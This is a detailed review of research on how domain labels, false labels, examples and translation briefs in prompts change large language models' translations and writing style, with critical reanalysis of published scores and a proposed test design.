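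The model's own hints worked better than random ones but not as well as correct ones, as we would expect if it often recognises the domain but sometimes gets it wrong. A random hint lowered the score of Hu and colleagues' model by only 0.33 BLEU compared with its own hint. The small loss from a bad hint may be why inferring the domain was safe here.

In English-to-Chinese translation, however, correct hints lowered BLEU from 30.43 to 29.65 on the domains the model had trained on, while random hints lowered it only to 30.10. Hu and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2 learned mostly from English text, so a hint can draw on much more knowledge of legal or medical writing in English than in Chinese. This explanation fits the averaging account, in which a label can only direct a model towards kinds of writing it has already learned.

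On 110 sentences translated from Chinese to English, human judges preferred the model with self-written hints in 32.7% of cases and the model with ordinary training in 20.0%, and called the rest a tie.

A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Hu and colleagues' hint method against ordinary training. On the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, the hint method scored slightly lower on both familiar domains (65.39 against 65.52) and unfamiliar ones (63.30 against 63.58). They had little reason to tune a method that competed with their own system, but if hints reliably helped, it should at least have matched ordinary training.

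### Recognising the domain without using it

*Translation with Thought* also compares DeepSeek-R1 under a general prompt and a domain-aware one. All 18 scores are identical to those from the 2025 experiment for the plain and "maintain style" prompts. The two papers share several authors and evidently report the same runs. The newer table leaves out the explicit label, so it adds no evidence on naming a domain.

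The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write out its reasoning for about 7,000 translations, once with the plain prompt and once with the domain-aware "maintain style" prompt. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. Training on the domain-aware set led to slightly better translations, by 0.23 BLEU and 0.22 COMET on familiar domains and by 0.55 and 0.17 on unfamiliar ones.

After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded translations that scored well on BLEU and COMET, the domain-aware model's lead on familiar domains grew to about six points on the combined quality score. However, the model also wrote 60% to 80% more reasoning, so its advantage may come partly from the extra reasoning as well as from attention to the domain.

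The most informative result for labels comes from the failures of their final system, which adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of the sentence. The researchers read the reasoning behind its 150 worst translations, ten from each of 15 domains. In one recurring pattern, the model identified the domain correctly but did not switch to that domain's terminology. In another, it chose the right word in its reasoning but used a different one in the translation.

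A domain label would not correct either failure, because the model had already identified the domain. In such cases, the prompt has to include the terms themselves or translations that use them.

### Examples in place of a label

Gao and colleagues also added one or five worked examples to their prompts for French–English and Spanish–English. The examples helped in every case, but they helped the bare prompt more than the prompts with a domain or direction label. The researchers suggest that the examples and the labels supply some of the same information.

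The averaging account predicts this result, because a label adds little when an example has already made the right kind of text very likely. The result also suggests that a label is most useful to people who have no examples at hand.

On Wikipedia sentences, Peng and colleagues found that the three examples most similar to the sentence being translated helped more than three random ones. Similar examples raised COMET by 1.6 points for English–Chinese and 1.1 for English–German, while random ones raised it by 1.1 and 0.6. The gains from similar examples are larger than any Peng and colleagues got from a domain label, although they measured the two on different texts. Man and colleagues' five random examples left Qwen's BLEU score for English–Chinese almost unchanged.

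The main limitation of retrieving examples is that the collection may contain nothing relevant to the text. A retrieval program will still return its closest match, which may mislead the model about the domain. Before any further training, Hu and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7b the one translation most similar to each test sentence, taken from a collection that covered only four domains. On German–English text from those domains, BLEU rose from 33.30 to 36.90. On text from other domains, it fell slightly, from 34.34 to 34.23, and it also fell in the other three translation directions. A user can write a correct domain label for any text, even in a field for which nobody has collected translations.

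Li and colleagues (2025) found that retrieved examples did better than retrieved terminology. This is plausible, because a list of terms gives the model translations for certain words, but an example also shows the expected sentence length, formality and stock phrases.

They also object that a popular multi-domain benchmark tests writing style more than subject matter. The German–English collection that Man and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used may have the same problem. It consists of IT texts, laws, medical texts, film subtitles and the Koran, which differ at least as much in style as in subject. A model could gain several BLEU points on such a test by imitating the phrasing of legislation or scripture without translating any specialist term more accurately.

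The objection fits some of the results for labels. With a label, DeepSeek-R1's legal translations moved closer to the reference wording, but their COMET scores barely changed. Qwen's BLEU score rose on spoken English with little improvement in its choice of word senses. But the objection does not explain Qwen's result on science, where the label improved how it translated ambiguous words and left BLEU unchanged. A correct label seems to influence both style and terminology, and BLEU mostly reflects the changes in style.

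If the objection is right, it also weakens Li and colleagues' finding that examples helped more than terminology. Examples show style, so a benchmark that rewards style will favour them, which may partly explain the result. In a drug leaflet or a patent, one wrong term can matter more than the tone of the whole text, so a short list of approved translations might be more useful than its effect on BLEU suggests.

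## Giving the model a wrong domain label

In 2023 tests, naming the correct domain slightly improved ChatGPT's translations, but the extra words might have helped regardless of their meaning. Peng et al. and Gao et al. therefore reran their test sentences with a false label. Both groups concluded that ChatGPT had used the label's content. Their scores support this conclusion, but less clearly than the two papers suggest, and the two sets of scores conflict on whether a false label is worse than none.

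### Swapping news and biomedical

Peng and colleagues made false labels by exchanging two true ones, so that news sentences got "biomedical" and sentences from the abstracts of medical papers got "news". The e-commerce sentences also got a wrong label, but the paper does not name it. These are the COMET scores:

| Test set | No label | Correct | Wrong | Correct − none | Correct − wrong | Wrong − none |
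|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, English–Chinese | 58.6 | 58.9 | 58.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Biomedical, Chinese–English | 58.7 | 59.6 | 58.4 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| News, English–Chinese | 58.8 | 59.6 | 57.9 | +0.8 | +1.7 | −0.9 |
| News, English–German | 63.1 | 63.2 | 62.0 | +0.1 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| E-commerce, English–Chinese | 68.2 | 68.6 | 67.1 | +0.4 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| Average | 61.5 | 62.0 | 60.8 | +0.5 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

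The researchers had predicted that ChatGPT would do worse with the wrong label than with the right one, and perhaps worse than with no label. It did worse with the wrong label than with the right one on all five test sets, and worse than with no label on four. More than half of the average gap between the two labels came from the wrong label making the output worse, as we would expect if ChatGPT usually recognised the domain without a label.

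Compared with no label, the false label barely changed BLEU, with differences from −0.6 to +0.2 points and an average loss of 0.1. ChatGPT probably rarely put medical terms into news stories, since those terms would not have matched the reference translations and should have lowered BLEU further.

The paper calls the losses significant but marks none of the wrong-label scores as statistically significant. The researchers may have marked only gains, since on the same English–Chinese news sentences a gain of 0.8 has the mark and a loss of 0.9 does not. The mark refers to a comparison with the no-label prompt, and the paper reports no test of the correct label against the wrong one.

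Labeling news as "biomedical" did more harm than labeling biomedical text as "news". A sentence full of drug names is almost certainly biomedical, whereas a news sentence can be about anything, including medicine. The label "news" also rules out very little. In Kobus and colleagues' tagged system, by contrast, wrong tags harmed medical text more than news. However, the two biomedical sets were by far the smallest, so their small losses are the least certain figures in the table.

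### A wrong label that raised the score

Gao and colleagues do not say which wrong labels they used. Their scores are in BLEU:

| Text | No label | Correct | Wrong | Correct − none | Correct − wrong | Wrong − none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 35.60 | 39.93 | 38.03 | +4.33 | +1.90 | +2.43 |
| E-commerce | 25.47 | 30.28 | 25.41 | +4.81 | +4.87 | −0.06 |
| Social media | 34.59 | 35.80 | 35.13 | +1.21 | +0.67 | +0.54 |
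| Conversation | 34.93 | 36.25 | 36.04 | +1.32 | +0.21 | +1.11 |
| Average | 32.65 | 35.57 | 33.65 | +2.92 | +1.91 | +1.00 |

The paper reports an average of 33.80 for the wrong label, which would be a gain of 1.15 over no label, but the four scores average 33.65.

A wrong label raised BLEU by a point on average, about a third of the correct label's gain. It produced more than half of the correct label's gain on news and more than four fifths on conversation.

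Gao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "is able to comprehend the provided domain information" and adjusts its translation accordingly. The e-commerce test set fits this conclusion best. The true label raised its score by almost five points, and with a false label the whole gain disappeared. But that set accounts for nearly two thirds of the total difference between right and wrong labels across the four sets. On the other three, the difference averages 0.93 points.

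They also write that the wrong label had a significant influence on quality, especially for news and e-commerce. This fairly describes the difference between right and wrong labels, which was largest for those two sets. As a warning to users it would be misleading, because news still scored 2.43 points higher with a wrong label than with no label.

### What else could explain the scores

Several explanations predict different results for the two differences that involve the wrong label:

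| Explanation | Correct − wrong | Wrong − none |
|---|---|---|
| The label's content steers the translation | Positive | Negative |
| Only the extra words matter, and they help | Zero | Positive |
| The text settles the domain, whatever the label | Zero | Zero |
| The wrong label is nearly right | Small | Positive, if the true label helps |
| Any false statement makes the output worse | Positive | Negative |

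Chance could account for many of the differences Gao and colleagues found. Their samples were small, and they report no significance tests. If ChatGPT's scores varied as much as those in the original BLEU data, and each prompt had its own random sentences, the difference between two of their averaged scores would have a standard error of roughly 1 to 2.3 points. The standard error would be smaller if they reused the same sentences for every prompt, as they probably did. The e-commerce result is too large to dismiss as chance, but the social media and conversation results could be due to it.

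A chance result for the bare prompt would also affect every comparison with it. On all four sets, the true label and the prompt that named the translation direction scored higher than the bare prompt, and the false label did too on three of them. If the bare prompt scored low by chance, all of these gains are too large, so they should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

The direction prompt, which adds a true statement that does not mention the domain, averaged 33.72, almost exactly the same as the prompt with the wrong domain label. Since both additions helped, the result suggests that ChatGPT gained something from a longer or more specific request. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, however, adding a false label never raised COMET. Their no-label prompt already contained a role line, so adding more words may have helped less, although the role line itself had made little difference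 to BLEU.

Some of the wrong labels may have been nearly right. If Gao and colleagues chose among their own four domains, they could have labelled conversation as "social media". Much of social media is conversation, so a difference as small as 0.21 would be unsurprising. The labels Peng and colleagues swapped are further apart in meaning, which may be one reason their false labels did more harm.

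The text may also have outweighed the label. This would explain why scores on biomedical abstracts fell so little, since the averaging account predicts that a false label has little effect on an unambiguous input. But it cannot explain the 2.43-point gain over using no label, because a model that ignored the false label would score the same as with no label.

The evidence for a difference between right and wrong labels is stronger than the evidence comparing either with no label. The correct label scored higher in all nine tests, five scored with COMET and four with BLEU. If the label's content made no difference and the tests were independent, all nine would favor the same label about once in 256 times. The tests are not fully independent, because they share a model and some share sentences, but the result still makes it likely that ChatGPT responded to the label's content. The evidence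 on whether a wrong label is worse than none is much weaker, because Peng and colleagues found an average loss and Gao and colleagues found an average gain.

### An objection from translation studies

He argues that using wrong domain information "requires careful justification" from the perspective of translation studies, but he does not develop the point. Someone in that field might say this because clients describe a text to help the translator, and a client who lied about it would learn little about good translation. Researchers in translation studies would more naturally ask which true information helps.

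Experiments include a false label to control for the extra words that a label adds to the prompt. False labels also occur in practice, for example when a company's software sends every document to the model with the label of the last project. In such cases, it is useful to know how the output with a wrong label differs from the output with none.

His second criticism, that labels such as "news-style" are too general to be informative, is harder to answer. If the true label carries little information, a false label of the same kind will carry little too, and comparing them will understate the effect a precise description could have.

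A vague label can also be read as an instruction. A translator given a medical abstract marked "news" might reasonably write for newspaper readers and replace technical terms with plain words. That translation would score lower against a technical reference, even though the translator had followed a plausible reading of the label.

Peng and colleagues' label described the translation system, not the sentence. A system that usually translates biomedical text can still receive a news story, so the prompt contained no false statement about the input, and the sensible response is to translate the story normally. Gao and colleagues' label was a false statement about the sentences themselves, which makes it a cleaner test of what a wrong label does.

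### Why a lower score does not show that the model followed the label

Ye and colleagues found that even a correct domain label can lower DeepSeek-R1's scores on IT and medical text. A lower score for a news story labelled "biomedical" therefore does not show that the model used medical wording.

A false statement can also distract a model by making it more likely to repeat an irrelevant word. In an experiment in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), models completed "Greece is located in" after reading a sentence about Japan. The true sentence "Japan is in Asia" made the answer "Asia" slightly more likely, while the false sentence "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" much more. Neither sentence is about Greece, so the models were not using relevant information. A false domain label might disturb a translation in a similar way.

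Irrelevant details can be just as disruptive. In experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, a name, such as Gustavo, or a favourite colour was enough to lower accuracy. They also compared expert personas from the right field, a related field and an unrelated one, such as an expert in quantum mechanics for fact-checking questions. A closer match sometimes helped, but the effect was often inconsistent or negligible. If a test of false domain labels doesn't also include an irrelevant label, researchers could therefore mistake general sensitivity to the prompt for a response to the domain.

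Level overall scores don't show that a wrong label had no effect, because the translation of particular words can still change. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) reports that when models translated text with a disrupted context, BLEU, COMET and chrF fell only slightly, but a measure focused on pronouns fell by 5 to 10 points. Most words in a sentence have the same translation whatever the context, so a large change in the few that don't may have little effect on the overall score. A change of this kind could have occurred in Peng and colleagues' experiment, even though the BLEU scores were nearly constant.

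### Counting the words that change sense

A stronger test would be to count how often a false domain label changes the translation of an ambiguous word to the sense used in that domain. Man and colleagues did not report a test with false labels, but their dictionaries and marked test sentences supply most of the material for one. They include "power", for example, which is usually translated as 权力 (authority) in news and 能量 (energy) in science.

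The test could work as follows:

1. Choose news sentences with a word that has one translation in news and another in science, and remove cases where the two translations are only synonyms.
2. Translate every sentence at temperature zero with no label, with the true label "news", with the false label "science" and with an irrelevant label such as "taken from a blue folder".
3. For each ambiguous word, record whether the translation has the news sense, the science sense or neither.
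4. Repeat the test with science sentences and the label "news".

The irrelevant label shows the effect of a longer prompt by itself. The reversed test in step 4 matters because one sense of "power" may be more common. If any disruption made the model more likely to translate "power" as 权力, its translations of science sentences labelled "news" would appear to follow the label even if the label's content had no effect.

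The table shows invented results for two models on 200 ambiguous words in news sentences.

| Label | Model A: news sense | Science sense | Neither | Model B: news sense | Science sense | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 20 | 20 |
| Irrelevant | 156 | 20 | 24 | 156 | 20 | 24 |
| "News" (true) | 168 | 14 | 18 | 168 | 14 | 18 |
| "Science" (false) | 130 | 50 | 20 | 130 | 21 | 49 |

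The false label reduces both models' accuracy from 80% to 65%, and their BLEU scores might well fall by the same amount, but their errors differ. Model A follows the label and translates 50 words in their science sense, up from 20 with the irrelevant label. Model B's count rises only from 20 to 21, and most of the words it no longer translates correctly become omissions or other errors.

One can also check Model A's result against chance. Suppose that when the false label replaced the irrelevant one, 34 words moved into the science sense and 4 moved out of it. If the label's content made no difference, moves in each direction should be about equally common, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. The test requires agreement on which Chinese words express which sense, but it doesn't require reference translations.

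The test sentences would have to be ambiguous. Man and colleagues' news example "It's clear he doesn't have any power" is suitable because "power" could also mean electricity. A sentence about a president's power to dissolve parliament would test only whether the label can override an obvious meaning. Sorting the sentences by ambiguity would show how clear a sentence has to be before the label starts to lose its influence.

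### False word meanings in newer models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a current model a false domain, genre or gender label and score the translation. The closest is a study of false word meanings, *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026), which gave nine models Mandarin sentences to translate into English, with a prompt that redefined one familiar word. For example, the prompt might say that 码农, an informal word for a programmer, means "apple". The study used 150 common nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments, and a program checked whether the translation contained the familiar meaning, the false one, both or neither.

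Without a definition, the models gave the familiar translation 86% of the time when the sentence suited the word and 71% when it did not. With a false definition from another category, they used the false meaning in 75% of translations and the familiar one in 19%. They used the false meaning 86% of the time when the sentence supported it, as in a question about ripeness, and still used it 64% of the time when the sentence supported the familiar meaning.

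In a second experiment, the false meaning came from the same category as the true one, so both fitted the sentence. This is closer to the problem of "power" in a short news sentence. The table shows how often the models used the false meaning, depending on how the prompt introduced it:

| Introduction | Meaning from another category (%) | Meaning from the same category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore any newly created rule | 59.7 | 63.4 |
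| Part of a language game | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| From a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| A bare dictionary entry | 82.0 | 87.4 |
| Use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5 | 87.9 |

Seven of the nine models used the false meaning more than half the time even when the prompt told them to ignore it. Wu and colleagues advise leaving unsuitable dictionary entries out of a prompt, because telling the model to ignore them may not work.

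In each of the four model families with a small and a large model, the large one adopted the false meaning more often. The overall rate of adoption ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98% for Gemma-3-27B.

Reasoning made the models differ further. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 used the false meaning in 29% of cases where the prompt told it to ignore the definition. With reasoning, it never did so, but it still used the supplied meaning almost every time under the other four introductions. Two Qwen3 models used the false meaning in nearly every translation when they reasoned first, even when the prompt told them not to.

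With the weaker wording "may mean", the models used the false meaning in 57% of cases instead of 75%. The drop was 25 percentage points when the sentence supported the familiar meaning and 11 when it supported the false one. The odds fell by more similar factors, 2.8 and 2.0 respectively. This roughly fits the averaging account, in which a weaker hint should reduce the odds by a similar factor whichever meaning the sentence supports. However, these figures are averages over very different models, so the comparison is only rough.

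The position of the definition mattered more than how often it appeared. Repeating it up to five times between the task and the sentence did not consistently increase the use of the false meaning, but putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised it from 75% to 87%. A test of domain labels should therefore keep the label in one place or vary its position deliberately.

These results show that false information in a translation prompt can strongly influence current models, even when the sentence contradicts it. A false domain label might not have as strong an effect as a false definition, though. A definition tells the model which word to write, whereas "taken from the science domain" leaves it to work out which words should change. Users are also entitled to define a word however they like, so a model that writes "apple" may be doing what it should. A domain label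 is a claim about the text, which the model can check by reading it.

### False labels about who wrote a text

Many newer tests of false labels give a model a text with a false label about who wrote it and ask the model to judge the text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident in different styles. They paired each passage with a version that GPT-4 had written in the same style. They then asked human readers and 13 models which version matched the style better, with no author labels, true labels or reversed labels. The table shows how often the readers and models chose GPT-4's version.

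| Labels | Human readers (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| True | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| Reversed | 61.5 | 64.1 |

The experiment compared no labels, true labels and reversed labels. Without labels, the models' choices were near 50%. With labels, the models favoured whichever passage was labelled as human. If the false labels had only confused them, their choices would have stayed near 50%. The extra words can't explain the result, because the true and reversed labels contained the same words. Simpler labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") gave a similar result, and so did a run at temperature zero.

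Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, also found that labels changed models' judgements. Four models assessed 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. Their assessments largely agreed when the prompt named no source, but agreed much less when it attributed the same statements to particular people or models.

The same kind of label can raise one model's scores and lower another's. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Anthropic's model gave higher scores to texts with a rival company's label, while Google's model gave them lower scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared no label, a true label and two false ones. The name "Claude" raised the scores for a blog post, and "Gemini" lowered them. The paper points out that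 a judge may be reacting to the reputation such names carry.

Judging literary style has no single right answer, so the text does little to limit a label's influence. Translation leaves less freedom because most words have only a few acceptable renderings. These experiments are therefore more useful for learning how to test for a label's influence than for estimating how large that influence would be in translation.

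### Whether the model points out the mistake

The most useful response to a false label may be a good translation with a short note that the text does not look biomedical. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report how often ChatGPT did this. Wu and colleagues did not count such notes either, because they recorded only which meaning appeared in the final answer.

Work on other tasks suggests that models often detect a problem without mentioning it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a maths problem that gave two contradictory amounts of yarn. The model picked one and calculated an answer without telling the user about the contradiction. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and o4-mini also failed to mention faulty premises in their replies, although they had identified them while reasoning.

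A normal translation under a wrong domain label could mean that the model missed the label, that the text outweighed it, or that the model recognised the mistake but did not mention it in the output. Researchers could look for the third case in models whose reasoning is visible. They would also have to score any remarks separately from the translation, because adding a warning would lower the BLEU score even if the user needed it.

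## Describing genre, audience and purpose at greater length

A label such as "social media" may settle the meaning of an ambiguous noun, but it doesn't show whether a sentence is a joke between friends or a complaint to an airline. The French for "I am glad that you agree" depends mostly on who is talking to whom, because "you" could be the informal "tu" or the formal "vous". German has the same distinction between "du" and "Sie".

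Professional translators usually get this information from a translation brief, which states what the translation is for, who will read it and what register it needs. Register is the way language varies with the situation, for example between a chat and a job application. The idea comes from skopos theory, in which the measure of a translation is how well it serves its purpose. In a prompt, a brief usually describes the text, as a label does ("a chat between friends"), and also gives directions ("keep it casual").

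### A large test of briefs

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The test used 504 English sentences that came with notes on domain, register and situation. Gemini 3 Flash turned each set of notes into an instruction of one to three sentences, which the researchers then edited by hand.

For "I am glad that you agree", the notes described a sarcastic chat between two female friends, and the instruction asked for a casual, sarcastic message. Without it, the model wrote "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", which is correct but stiff. With it, the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement."

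Four Gemma models translated the sentences into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Every prompt also contained three fixed worked examples. A model judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100. The translation rating measures how well the meaning survives, and "adaptedness" measures how well the translation fits the tone and context in the instruction. The judge always saw the instruction but not whether the translating model had received it. These are averages over the five languages:

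| Model | Adaptedness, no instruction | Adaptedness, instruction | Rating, no instruction | Rating, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 63.9 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 74.2 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 82.6 | 91.7 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 87.2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 97.7 |

GPT-5.4 gained 10.4 points for adaptedness and 3.7 for the rating, about as much as the largest Gemma model. The smallest model often failed outright when given an instruction. In Javanese, the share of its output that was in the wrong language or not a translation rose from 7.0% to 45.5%.

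The gains depended on the kind of text. For the 27B model, instructions raised adaptedness by 16.5 points on conversation and 14.8 on social media comments, but by only 2.5 on how-to text. The researchers repeated the test on a second collection, with 997 passages per language. Instructions raised adaptedness on social media text by 20 to 26 points in French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, but barely changed it on news (−1.1, +2.2 and −0.2 points).

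Merx and colleagues suggest that models write in a fairly formal register by default, which suits news but not chat. They tested this by counting how often the 27B model chose formal wording when nobody had specified a register. In German it did so in 78.0% of call-centre sentences but only 10.6% of casual ones, so it was already inferring much of the situation from the text. Across seven languages, the more often the model was formal in casual chat, the worse its uninstructed translations of social media text scored for adaptedness (rank correlation −0.96), but there was no such relationship for news.

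The researchers also tested the two parts of the instructions separately. In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, the description of the situation alone produced 69% to 86% of the full gain in adaptedness, slightly more than the directions about tone did. In Javanese, the description produced only 42% and the directions 79%. A model apparently has to have learned how friends talk in a language before a description like "a chat between friends" helps much. This fits the averaging account of labels.

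### When the judge and the metric disagree

The reference-based scores, by contrast, were lower with instructions. The 27B model's score on XCOMET, a version of COMET that also detects errors, fell by 0.014 to 0.049 in all five languages, and its score on chrF++, a variant of chrF, fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points. For 21% to 50% of sentences in conversation and social media text, the judge preferred the instructed translation while XCOMET scored the uninstructed one higher. For formal text the figure was closer to 10%.

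One reason is that the reference translations were rather formal, so a casual translation resembled them less. A study that relies only on such scores could conclude that a useful description makes translations worse.

But XCOMET may be right. In the French example, "finalement" implies that the friend took some time to agree, which the English does not. A translator could defend the addition as a way to convey sarcasm, but a reader who wanted only the original meaning could fairly object.

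The judge may also reward visible compliance with the instruction. If the instruction asks for a casual tone, for example, the judge may favor a translation full of slang even where the slang doesn't belong. Merx and colleagues tested part of this problem by having the judge rate the 27B model's French and Khmer translations again without the instruction. For French, a gain of 2.4 points in translation rating became a loss of 2.3, and for Khmer, a gain of 1.2 became a loss of 3.4. They note that a judge without the instruction may count a justified change as an error, and that they had no human ratings to check this version of the judge against.

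They also hid the source sentence from the judge instead, and the gain in adaptedness remained (12.7 points in French and 7.2 in Khmer). They take this as support for their main result, but it doesn't answer the objection about compliance, because the judge still had the instruction. Without the source, the judge also couldn't tell whether a translation had added something.

The human ratings have a similar limitation. One native speaker per language rated 160 translations and could see the instruction while doing so. Their adaptedness scores correlated with the judge's at 0.82 in French but only 0.54 in Khmer. There is good evidence that instructed translations sound more like what the user requested, but much weaker evidence that they preserve the meaning better.

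### Tests without a judge

Merx and colleagues' most convincing evidence that the content of a description matters comes from a test without a judge. The 27B model translated sentences into eight languages, once with a prompt for formal language and once for informal. People had marked the formal and informal wordings in reference translations of these sentences. Choosing at random would score 50%. The model chose the right form 95.0% of the time with a plain label such as "Use formal register", and 93.1% of the time with a description of the social situation that never mentioned formality.

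Since the same sentences appeared with opposite descriptions, extra words alone cannot explain the result.

The 93.1% is slightly inflated because the researchers replaced one description that had failed, a public forum where two people have just met, with a professional conference. They had expected the forum to produce formal language, but it did so only 7.4% of the time in German, compared with 89.8% in Hindi. The informal German was probably appropriate, since Germans usually address strangers online informally. The test also excludes translations that contain none of the marked wordings, which removed most of the Japanese output.

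Users don't always write a brief, so the researchers also had models write their own from the surrounding paragraph. Gemma 4's own instruction produced 80% of the adaptedness gain from the edited instructions. This seems to conflict with Man and colleagues' finding that models did worse when they had to identify the domain first, but Gemma had a whole paragraph to work from and could describe the situation in its own words.

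A self-written brief can also leave out a detail the translation needs. In another test without a judge, only the previous sentence showed whether a person was a man or a woman. The 27B model translated the gender correctly 47.0% of the time with the sentence alone, 67.5% with the surrounding text, 60.7% with its own brief and 72.9% with a supplied instruction.

### Briefs and personas with human raters

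In a comparison of GPT-4 personas on a single article, He also tested a brief that named the magazine, the website that would publish the translation, the readers and the article's aim. The four lecturers gave the resulting translation an average of 4.5 out of 10, the same as for the basic prompt. The "author" persona received 5.5, the "translator" persona 5.75 and the published human translation 7.5. When the lecturers graded the article in ten segments, the brief came last, but only one point out of 100 below the basic prompt. The basic prompt already contained a small part of a brief, because it said that the translation was for professional use.

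A newer study by Lai and Li (2026), the same paper that reviews He's work, supports using a brief. They had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese. They wrote four prompts: a plain request, an expert role, a description of the editorial, and a brief that gave the role, description, readers and purpose. They used each prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, producing 48 translations.

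Two annotators with professional experience of Spanish–Chinese translation marked the errors and agreed on a single record for each translation. The score starts at 10 and falls by 0.1 to 0.5 per error. Each row in the table covers 12 translations.

| Prompt | Human score | Major style errors per translation | Mistranslations in total | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.84 | 2.0 | 0 | 48.80 |
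| Expert role | 8.35 | 0.9 | 3 | 48.28 |
| Description of the text | 8.30 | 1.3 | 3 | 48.37 |
| Brief | 8.66 | 0.5 | 3 | 46.59 |

The annotators ranked the brief first and the plain request last, but the brief had the lowest BLEU score and the plain request the highest. The brief reduced the number of awkward phrases from 38 to 19, but the number of unidiomatic ones stayed at about 40 with every prompt. All nine mistranslations came from the three longer prompts. Nine is too few to prove a pattern, but one would expect more mistranslations if these prompts encourage freer translation.

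Lai and Li report that the brief's advantage is statistically significant across 12 pairs of translations. But the pairs come from only four articles, each translated with the same prompt in three languages, so they are far from independent. If each article counted once, their test could not produce a p-value below 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Still, the brief beat the plain request in all 12 pairs. Lai and Li kept only the annotators' joint decisions, so they report no figures for agreement between annotators.

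This result is compatible with He's, since the models and texts differed and the samples were tiny. The newer brief also included a role, which He's did not. An earlier study, *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025), tested longer specifications of this kind, and human evaluators preferred the model's translations to the official human ones. Merx and colleagues say that evaluations of this kind have typically used three to five passages.

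The language of the prompt made no meaningful difference in Lai and Li's study, where Spanish and English prompts both averaged 8.33 and Chinese prompts 8.20. However, raters in Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni's *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation* preferred translations produced by prompts in the target language. GPT-5.1 translated 40 advertising and biomedical texts between Spanish and Italian, and 10 or 11 raters per set of ten texts chose the version they would rather revise. Excluding ties, they chose the version from the target-language prompt over the one from an English prompt about 65% of the time.

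The raters saw only translations from the prompt resembling a brief, because changing the prompt's language had altered those most. For Italian advertisements, the change altered about 83 characters of the Spanish translation with that prompt, and about 30 with a plain request. Lai and Li's averages include short prompts, so they could hide a small effect of this kind, although the two studies also differ in model and language pair.

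### Asking for a genre in free writing

A genre instruction could in principle affect all the grammar of a text that a model writes from scratch, because there is no source text to follow as there is in translation. Researchers often measure this with the linguist Douglas Biber's list of about 67 features, which includes pronouns, passives and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "development"). Conversation tends to have many pronouns and verbs, and academic prose many nouns.

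For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took thousands of texts from six genres, including news, fiction, academic writing and television scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. The prompt didn't need to name the genre, since a long sample is a stronger cue than a label.

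Even so, GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as the human authors and nominalisations 2.1 times as often. It used passives that don't name the agent about half as often as they did. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Human writers use such words mostly in fiction, but GPT-4o used them in every kind of text. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

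A prompt that describes a situation is closer to a label. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, wrote such prompts for conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, fiction and news. For fiction, they told the model it was taking part in an online writing forum and gave it a story idea from that forum. They compared the features of each model's texts with those of human texts, using the difference between two samples of human text as a baseline. All seven models differed from human writing in every setup. The closest model varied with genre, not with model size.

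These studies compare models with people rather than comparing prompts with and without a named genre, so they are better at showing which habits survive a genre cue than which features the cue changes. *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated bibliography, offers some evidence of change. It summarises an experiment where ChatGPT imitated ten well-known nineteenth-century authors. The name in the prompt clearly affected the output, but the result was closer to caricature than imitation. ChatGPT's sentences were longer and more complex than the real ones. It also wrote more about female characters when imitating women and more about male characters when imitating men, exaggerating the difference between the actual authors.

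Dense, noun-heavy prose is the models' most consistent habit. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), models also continued human texts. According to *llm style*, the study found a similar shift towards dense prose, though the size of the shift varied a lot between models, and the models matched Czech style much less well than English. The habit appears even when models are asked for minimal edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models given that instruction for essays used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. People who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

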